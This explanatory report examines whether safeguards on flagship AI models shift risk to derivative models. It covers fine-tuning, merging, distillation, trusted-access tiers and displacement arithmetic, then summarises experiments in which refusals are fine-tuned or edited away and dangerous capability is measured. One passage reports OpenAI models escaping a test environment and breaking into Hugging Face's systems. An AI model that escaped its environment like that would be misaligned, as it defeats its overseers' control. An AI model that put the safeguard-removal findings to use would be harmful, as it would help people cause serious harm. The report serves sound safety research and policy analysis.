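# Do Safeguards on Flagship AI Models Leave the Risk in Less-Governed Derivatives?

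## Derivative models and the claim about them

A derivative model is an AI model made from another one by training the original further, editing it, compressing it, merging it with others, or training a new model on its answers. The term also covers a single model that a company offers to different customers under different safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm.

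Much of the work on AI safety focuses on flagship models. A flagship is a developer's most capable model, or the one it keeps under its strictest safeguards. Leading companies base their heaviest controls on capability, and lawmakers have mostly targeted the same few systems. Critics reply that a flagship behind filters and account checks may be the safest model in its family, and that the danger lies in related models that fewer people monitor. Toh and Jain (2026) warn in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that testing a released model for safety reveals little about the models other people make from it.

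People often pair this claim with a stronger one, that safeguards on flagships pushed the danger into derivatives. The two need separate treatment because the first could be true even if the second is false.

### How one model becomes another

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, software runs the network through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished model is a file of these weights, along with some fairly ordinary code to run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few people can afford that, so most who want their own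 model start from someone else's.

If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of data. For example, a developer can train a general model further on many radiological images so that it can read scans. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the technique works the same way whatever the behaviour, so later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. A cheaper variant leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which changes the model's behaviour when someone loads the two together.

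Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts a model to roughly a quarter of its size, according to figures in *Quantization concepts*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a very large public repository of models. A model with seven billion weights would shrink from about 28 gigabytes to 7, which a good home computer can hold. The rounding shifts the weights slightly, though quantization isn't intended to change the model's character.

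Merging needs no new training at all. In its simplest form, which *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of family trees among models, also calls "souping", someone averages the weights of several parents. With two parents, each weight in the new model is

w = a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the matching weights in the parents and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the first parent counts. The parents must have the same layout, or there would be no matching weights to average.

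Distillation, by contrast, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model, without needing the teacher's weights. Anyone who can put enough questions to a closed model can in principle distil it, so, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the method can spread advanced capabilities even when the developer never releases the weights. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a capable teacher.

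This difference makes derivatives hard to count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation likewise lists four relationships to a base model (fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge), but not distillation. Suppose someone fine-tunes a small open-weight model on answers from a closed flagship. The result would naturally be labeled a fine-tune of the small model, a label that omits the flagship. On the wider definition used here, it is a derivative of both.

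### Built-in and hosted safeguards

Built-in safeguards come from a model's training, and the most familiar is its tendency to refuse some requests. Developers can also filter texts on subjects such as biological weapons out of the training data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. Whoever serves the model can run hosted safeguards alongside it, such as software that screens requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, identity checks, and account bans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides safeguards into three categories, which are defences inside the model, defences in the software around it, and procedures such as outside audits and checks on customers.

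Hosted safeguards don't come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a content filter with an open-weight model, and this may help honest businesses that want one for their own products. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially disable the filter.

A downloaded model keeps its built-in safeguards, so anyone who runs it as published will meet the same refusals as other users. But anyone with the file can also train the model further. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make the job laborious. Someone removing refusals has to change how the model responds to requests it may already be able to answer, but if the safeguard is that the model lacks certain knowledge, they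 have to supply that knowledge.

The developer also cannot fully withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights and could not recall in the same way. A repository can take down a harmful model, which will stop many casual users, but copies already downloaded will remain.

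However, how much oversight a derivative gets depends a good deal on whose computer it runs on. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company that runs the model for them. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity, acknowledges that such a company may be able to monitor use, whereas nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service. Customers have stripped safeguards that way, but Toh and Jain note that the provider can detect the attempt and cut off access, because the altered model never leaves its servers.

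### Four kinds of derivative

The largest and most loosely defined group consists of altered copies of open-weight models, including fine-tunes, adapters, compressed versions and merges, which anyone can make without asking the developer. Most have nothing to do with misuse. People adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, for example. The most important copies for the critics' case are safeguard-removed models, which are published after being altered to no longer refuse requests, often under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Someone else, perhaps in another country, may then merge a fine-tuned model into a new one, and responsibility gets harder to assign at each step.

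An open-weight flagship is not a derivative merely because it is open. GLM-5.3 counts as a derivative of a closed model only if someone shows that its makers distilled one. Altered copies that others make of GLM-5.3 are derivatives of it, whatever its own origins. If someone does harm with an unmodified open-weight flagship, that is evidence about open release, not about derivatives.

Companies also make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distil their models to make cheaper versions for customers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) identifies Gemini 3 Pro as the model behind the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. These smaller versions normally stay on the company's servers, so the company can apply every hosted safeguard it uses on the flagship. It chooses whether to apply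 them all, usually based on the tier it assigns to the smaller model. A tier is a class of models or users that gets a given set of safeguards.

Companies also offer versions to vetted users, through schemes often called trusted access. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. OpenAI relaxes its filters for approved security specialists but still blocks things like credential theft. The weights of these versions can be identical to the flagship's, so they are unusual derivatives, but they are relevant here because they are deliberately less guarded. They can also overlap with the smaller versions. For example, The Decoder reports that Google tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash for cybersecurity work and restricts access to the result.

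The last group is rivals' models trained on a flagship's outputs, a practice called distillation that the flagship's maker has usually forbidden. The rival decides what safeguards the distilled model has. The model's origin is also harder to prove than in the other groups. Researchers can compare an altered copy's weights with those of the original, but with a distilled model they have to rely on its behaviour or on traffic recorded by the flagship's owner. If the rival publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can make altered copies of it.

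### The claim in four links

"The risk is in the derivatives" combines three assertions, and "safeguards on flagships put it there" adds a fourth. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

The first, safeguard loss, is that the derivative lacks the safeguards its parent had. For hosted safeguards on a downloaded model, this is true almost by definition. For built-in safeguards, it is an empirical question, and it could be false. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers methods that blend a model trained for harmlessness with a more capable one so that the merged model keeps the harmlessness training. Some of these methods give extra influence to the weights that matter most for safe behaviour. A distilled student might also pick up its teacher's refusals if they are among the answers it trains on. Anthropic thinks that models built through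 illicit distillation are unlikely to retain safeguards, which is a testable prediction.

Experiments test this link most directly by giving the parent and derivative models the same harmful requests and comparing their compliance rates, the share of requests each model answers. Testing an open-weight model as it stands isn't enough, because others can alter it again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning, but concedes that it is still unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

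The claim also depends on whether capabilities transfer to the derivative, because a model that agrees to everything but knows very little is not much help to an attacker. Small size, heavy compression or careless editing may each remove some of what made the parent dangerous, and a student model may copy its teacher's style better than its teacher's skill. Compliance rates can't settle this, because a model can comply and still give a wrong answer. The relevant evidence comes from testing the derivative's own abilities, in biology or hacking for example, and comparing them with the flagship's. Uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with a model's help and with, say, an ordinary internet connection, are better still.

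The comparison with an ordinary baseline gives a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is the right measure for judging a single derivative, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases, even when each release looked acceptable by itself. The thousandth copy of a model with its safeguards removed may add almost no risk beyond the first, even though the first may have added a lot.

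Thinner oversight is the claim that fewer people test the derivative, monitor its use, or have the power to stop that use. The evidence comes mostly from company policies, laws, and the rules of public repositories. Counts of published models help show how hard oversight is, since no regulator or laboratory can easily examine thousands of variants. But they measure only supply, and a model that nobody has downloaded has harmed no one. This link looks weakest for versions released to vetted users, because the model has fewer safeguards but its users quite possibly face more scrutiny.

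If those three hold for some derivative, and somebody has the motive and means to misuse it, then that derivative poses a risk. The remaining link, displacement, is a claim about the cause of that risk, namely that people who would have misused the flagship run into its safeguards, give up on it and switch to a derivative. But someone who misuses a derivative may have preferred it from the start because it was free, private or already on their computer. Others who are blocked by the flagship's safeguards may abandon the attempt, or find a way past the safeguards and keep using the flagship.

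Only evidence about behaviour can distinguish between these explanations. Records of misuse show which models offenders used, and accounts of users whom a flagship refused or banned may show where they went next. The best evidence would show what the same people would have done if the flagship had had no safeguards, but no record contains that. Evidence is most lacking where the claim most needs it, because models run on private computers send no logs to anyone. An absence of recorded displacement is therefore only weak evidence that none occurs, and it is not evidence that displacement does occur.

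This last link matters in practice because if flagship safeguards did not drive the risk into derivatives, loosening them would leave the derivatives as dangerous as before and add a dangerous flagship. Even if safeguards do push some attackers to derivatives, they can still reduce the total harm. Suppose a flagship turns away 100 would-be attackers who would each have done the same amount of harm, 40 of them move to a derivative, and the derivative lets them do half as much. The safeguards have still prevented 80 per cent of the harm. They would achieve nothing only if everyone moved and the derivative served them just as well, and they would do net harm only if the move made things worse, for instance by taking attackers out of sight of people who might have caught them.

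Controls on a flagship could also increase the supply of derivatives. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says that laboratories there have used resellers and fraudulent accounts to get outputs to train on. Such a restriction might encourage a competitor to build a substitute, or it might only make it harder to do what the competitor would have done anyway to save money. Either way, the competitor wants a better product. Whether anyone later uses that product to do harm, and whether they do so because a flagship refused them, are separate questions.

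## Arguments about whether blocked misuse moves elsewhere

Displacement is plausible because switching models takes little effort. Someone who asks a flagship model for help breaking into a company's network and is refused can try another model a minute later, and keep trying until one answers. If everyone with bad intentions did this, the safeguards on any single model would only affect which model they used, and the danger to the public would depend on the least guarded model capable of the task.

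Most people whose misuse is blocked would need no technical skill to move elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users never alter a model's weights, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework a whole model, and the best-resourced actors can match a developer's money and computing power. But once a professional team has stripped out a model's safeguards and republished it, ordinary users only have to download it. One cautious company can't prevent this by keeping its own weights private. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that another company can freely publish a model that the first considered too dangerous to open.

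Some developers have written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found at least six companies that measure the risk of their own models partly against what competitors have released. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that keeping their own safeguards at full strength does little to lower the total risk if a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. OpenAI added that it would still stay more protective than the rival.

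The assumption that nearly everyone the flagship turns away will move elsewhere, and lose little by moving, can lead to opposite policies. A critic of derivatives concludes that they need controls as strict as the flagship's, while a company under commercial pressure may conclude that the flagship's controls are wasted effort.

### Reasons misuse might not move

A person acting on curiosity or a passing grudge may give up at the first refusal, and running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some patience. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This limits their own point about republished copies, because even though a team needs to strip the safeguards only once, everyone who wants to use a very large copy still needs the hardware to run it or a host willing to run it for them.

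The second reply is that smaller copies, which run on ordinary computers, are usually less capable. This reinforces the first reply, because the derivatives that are easiest to use tend to help least. How much protection this gives depends on the crime. A fraudster writing scam emails doesn't need the best model, and someone making a fake nude of a classmate needs only a modest image generator, but someone trying to break into a well-defended network might need a flagship's full capabilities.

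Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders time. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, calls this interval the "policymaking runway" in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Most laws take longer than that to pass, but defenders can patch a lot of software in the time. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that let selected security firms use advanced models to look for flaws in widely used software. If the firms fix a flaw before an equally capable derivative appears, the derivative's users cannot exploit it.

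The last reply is that even if misuse moves to unguarded models, those models also have benefits. NTIA notes that security teams have fine-tuned open models to build attack-detection tools, which lets them analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company. Defenders have also turned to open models when flagship models refused to help them. This is a good argument in computer security, where attackers and defenders both want to find the same flaws. It is much weaker for fake nudes, because the victim gains nothing from access to the same image generator.

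### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these replies combine. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, each of which would succeed on an unguarded flagship and do one unit of harm. Safeguards stop 900 of them. Half of those 900 move to a derivative that is 60 per cent as effective, so they do 450 × 0.6 = 270 units of harm. The 100 attempts that got past the safeguards do another 100. The total is 370 units, so the safeguards have cut harm by 63 per cent, but 73 per cent of the remaining harm comes through the derivative.

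For any number of attempts N, let b be the share that safeguards block, d the share of blocked attempts that move, and e the derivative's effectiveness relative to the flagship. Then

harm = N·[(1 − b) + b·d·e]

and safeguards reduce harm by a fraction b·(1 − d·e). If they block anything at all, they fail to help only when d·e reaches 1, as when everyone moves and the derivative works just as well. They do net harm only when d·e goes above 1, for example because a specialised derivative did the job better than the flagship, or because people made many more attempts once nobody was watching.

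| Invented case | b | d | e | Total harm | Reduction | Share through derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 370 | 63% | 73% |
| Few people move | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 154 | 85% | 35% |
| Most move to a strong derivative | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 829 | 17% | 88% |
| Stricter flagship safeguards | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 307 | 69% | 97% |

These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured d for AI misuse. In the last row, stricter safeguards reduce total harm but raise the share that comes through derivatives to 97 per cent. This is why critics and defenders of flagship safeguards can disagree while looking at the same facts, and why a high share is not evidence that the safeguards failed.

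The derivative's share of harm isn't evidence of displacement either. If the original example also included 200 attempts by people who would have used the derivative whatever safeguards the flagship had, those attempts would do 120 units of harm at the same 60 per cent effectiveness. The derivative's share would rise from 73 to 80 per cent, although no safeguard caused the increase.

The example also treats all attempts as equally harmful. If the few people able to do the most damage are also the most likely to keep looking for another model, the share of harm that moves will be much larger than the share of attempts that moves. This matters most for rare catastrophes such as a biological attack, where the average user's behaviour is a poor guide to the risk.

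### What crime prevention researchers found

Criminologists have studied similar displacement, for example whether burglars move to the next street when a town makes one street harder to burgle. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26 per cent of the 574 observations from these evaluations. In 27 per cent it found the reverse, "diffusion of benefit", where crime also fell outside the area or category that the measure targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. In the terms of the worked example, d·e was usually below 1.

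The 26 per cent figure is the share of observations that showed some sign of displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it should not be used as d in the formula. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives separate figures of 23 per cent for movement to another place, 33 per cent for a change of target and 22 per cent for a change of tactics. Switching from a flagship to a derivative is most like a change of tactics, since the offender commits the same crime with a different tool. The 22 per cent figure comes from only 49 observations, 11 of which showed displacement. The Center also explains that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide.

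Still, in the later *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefit was more likely. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a case that resembles AI companies' identity checks. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no shift to the other crimes they considered plausible alternatives.

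The usual reasons for low displacement fit AI poorly. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and moving takes time and exposes them to unfamiliar risks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement is more likely when other opportunities are close by and familiar. A derivative on a website is about as close as an opportunity can be, and it is familiar because users type the same requests into a similar box.

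Whether offenders move elsewhere also depends on their motive. A casual shoplifter probably won't travel across town because the local shop has fitted alarms, but career criminals and people who need the money are more likely to look for another target. By analogy, refusals might deter many of the people who misuse AI on impulse but do little to stop a ransomware gang. Researchers may also miss displacement when offenders move somewhere that produces no data, such as a model on a private computer. The crime studies give good reason to doubt that displacement is automatic, but they don't show how common it is among people who misuse AI.

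### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The question of whether blocked misuse moves elsewhere is closely related to a dispute over how much harm one more unguarded model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step way to assess this marginal risk for models with downloadable weights. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend against the added risk and to state the assumptions behind the answer.

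Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They said this meant that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though it did not make the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Forgers had used Photoshop for years, but once someone publishes an image model fine-tuned to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill can use it. The added risk in this case comes largely from derivatives. Kapoor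 and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but they considered a crackdown on versions tailored for abuse feasible and warranted.

The first judgement now looks weak. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Uren reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and he expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking soon. This is a reason to redo the analysis with current facts rather than abandon the method, since Kapoor and colleagues said that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

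A more basic objection is that the answer depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, distinguishes two baselines for judging a new model, a world without modern AI and the most dangerous model already available. The second allows small increases in risk to build up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens this build-up to the fable of the frog in slowly heating water. In an example from the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, also with invented numbers, ten companies each increase risk by 1 per cent in a month, so the total rises by about 10 per cent. At that pace, the risk would roughly triple in a year.

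Before releasing the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI concluded that release could add new biological-risk capabilities. It also concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available, and went ahead. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call comparison with available models sensible on its face but object that it rests on "a moving target". Once gpt-oss was out, it became part of the baseline for the next release.

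Williams and colleagues add that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model by overestimating what it can do or missing safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. Relaxing safeguards may do harm even if the company judges correctly. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly guarded model, and attackers may be able to combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

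These are strong objections to using the latest bad release as the only baseline. Some comparison is still needed, because without one a regulator could restrict a model for supplying information that anyone can find in a library. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its current rivals, would keep the method's advantage and show the accumulated increase.

### NTIA's decision to wait

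NTIA faced this problem when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required a report on open-weight models. It published the report in July 2024 after collecting 332 public comments. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, greater than the risk from other technology or smaller models, and greater than the risk from open weights already in circulation. NTIA concluded that the available evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

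NTIA opposed restrictions partly because it argued that if other countries kept publishing capable models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did, while American researchers would lose access and investment might move abroad. It also thought a ban would cut off much of the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was wise.

Waiting is risky because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that official bodies, including NTIA, have recognised restriction as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is still no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restriction. The plan also lost political support when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

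NTIA's third condition has the same moving baseline that critics find in company policies, though NTIA anticipated this and said that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute another. For derivatives, the size threshold is a more serious gap. The executive order covered only models with tens of billions of weights, and NTIA treated ten billion as the cut-off. Yet NTIA noted that people were using open models well below that size to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. A rule using the same definition would not have covered the derivatives that people were already using to do some of the clearest harm.

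### Limits on open release, or defences against it

Most advocates of limits do not ask for a general ban. Özcan and colleagues want conditions that tighten as models become more capable. In high-stakes fields, some weights might be available only to verified users. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because the first clear proof of danger could be the catastrophe itself. Tse and colleagues would set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, and would judge open-weight models by what a well-resourced team could make them do after fine-tuning. They recommend releasing risky models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

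One can hold this position without proving that blocked misuse moves elsewhere and without opposing open models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing their risks, Casper says open models spread power more widely and make a great deal of safety research possible, and he argues for better safeguards and monitoring rather than prohibition.

Opponents of limits on open-weight AI have the support of more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, which backed an open letter in favour of the technology in July 2026. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes seriously the users' argument that only an open-weight model can really belong to its user, because a company can change the terms on which it offers a closed one. Uren opposes an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models because American firms have good reasons to use them,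 including lower cost and being able to run them on their own hardware.

Alexander doubts that open release of very capable models can last, but he wouldn't spend effort on banning it now. He expects criminals to cause some damaging but limited disasters first, after which governments will act quickly. He accepts the main risk of waiting, which is that AI could improve so fast that a very large biological attack comes without a small one first. Someone who finds that risk intolerable has reason to want limits in advance, even if Alexander is right about how governments usually behave.

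In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that society can rely on keeping capable models out of reach, because they expect such models to remain widely available. They therefore look beyond aligning models and stopping their spread to resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more rigorously. Such measures work the same way whichever model an attacker used. In the worked example, if better defences halved the damage from every successful attempt, total harm would fall from 370 to 185, and nobody would need to find out where the attackers came from.

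But someone has to build those defences in time. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* says there is "no plan at all" for defending against many of the most serious risks from open models. Tse and colleagues, who also favour resilience, say its success depends on whether defences improve faster than open models become more capable and reach attackers. Where defences take years to build, limits on release could provide some of that time, but only if enough of the companies able to publish a comparable model observe them.

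## Experiments on modified copies of open-weight models

Most experiments on modified copies measure whether a model's refusals survive further training, and a few also measure what the modified model can do.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. The researchers tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's own service. They used 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share of answers that got a 5.

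They then trained both models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Another ordinary dataset caused somewhat smaller rises. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo to undo its safeguards raised the share far more, from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, for less than 20 cents. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not flag the attempt.

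Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons for the accidental loss. Learning something new may partly erase a network's safety training, and training for helpfulness may conflict with training for caution. The loss was also uneven, with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeding more often than others, perhaps because the original safety training covered those subjects less well. Mixing examples of refusals into the harmless data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8 per cent to between 20 and 22 per cent, still about four times the original rate. It stayed in that range however many examples the researchers added.

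Both models are obsolete, so these percentages are only of historical interest, but later work has confirmed that deliberate fine-tuning removes refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification, and every model lost its safeguards to at least one of them. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was, and the highest-scoring version of each model scored above 0.74. They counted a version only if its score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth, which excluded modifications that badly damaged the model's general knowledge.

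The accidental effect is less consistent. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes removes most of a model's refusals, sometimes removes very few, and occasionally makes the model more cautious.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Compliance rates leave out what a model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to combine willingness and knowledge in one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

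E = c × k

Here c is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and k is the share of questions it gets right on a test of related knowledge. The safety gap is a model's E with its safeguards removed minus its E as published.

For biology, the researchers measured c with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and k with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves. Models rarely refuse such questions, so the test measures knowledge more or less separately from willingness to answer.

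For example, the published version of the Llama model with 8 billion weights answered almost none of the dangerous requests, so its E was about zero. After the researchers trained its refusals away, it answered 73 per cent of them. It still got 73 per cent of the knowledge questions right, so E rose to 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53.

The table gives the biology results for two model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with the same kind of deliberate fine-tuning throughout. The values in the last three columns come from multiplying the published figures.

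| Model (billions of weights) | Knowledge score | Compliance before | Compliance after | E before | E after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8 | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70 | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405 | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
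| Qwen 0.5 | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7 | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32 | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72 | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This holds as a trend, but the gap dips for the 70-billion-parameter Llama because the published model already answered 18 per cent of the dangerous requests. The trend also has different causes in the two families. Larger Llama models contain more knowledge, and removing their refusals exposes it. The small Qwen models hardly refused anything before the training, so there was little safeguard to remove, and the smallest became less compliant afterwards. Much of the widening among the Qwen models comes from better refusals in the larger originals.

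These figures partly support critics of derivatives. On this measure, an 8-billion-weight Llama without refusals (0.53) is far more dangerous than the intact 405-billion flagship (0.03). But the flagship without refusals scores higher still, at 0.68. When a flagship is open-weight, its own altered copies are the most worrying derivatives, at least in the hands of people who can run them.

The researchers also tried a different removal technique, which raised compliance to at least 98 per cent in every model with 7 billion or more weights on which they could run it. This technique barely affected the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions, whereas fine-tuning cut the 8-billion-weight Llama's quality score from 93 to 70 per cent. An attacker can therefore sometimes make a model compliant without making it much less useful.

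Tests with the toolkit also confirmed that safeguards can disappear by accident. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 harmless examples, many of which showed the model declining a bad request. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance on the biology questions still rose from under 1 per cent to 86 per cent, higher than after the deliberate fine-tuning. The 405-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 3 to 77 per cent.

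Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy because it does not include the accuracy of dangerous answers. Measuring that would require realistic, high-risk questions with expert answers. They knew of no such set, and publishing one would itself be hazardous. In using the product, they assume that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless test questions about similar subjects. If it is less accurate on dangerous requests, E overstates the danger.

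The knowledge test offers four options per question, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. The 1-billion Llama's 0.33 after modification is therefore less alarming than it looks. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can guide someone through weeks of laboratory work. The measure is much more useful for comparing versions of one model than for estimating how many people could do harm with it.

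### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals exposes what a model already knows, but a well-funded attacker might also teach it more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this possibility through malicious fine-tuning, training gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, in biology and cybersecurity.

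The researchers imagined an attacker who was expert in training models, could collect specialised data, and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using the training systems behind OpenAI's own reasoning models, though few real attackers could match those systems. They easily reduced the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

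OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold called High capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, below that level, so o3 served as a point of comparison.

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. These tests covered skills such as troubleshooting experiments and recalling practical know-how. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built extra training data to address that weakness.

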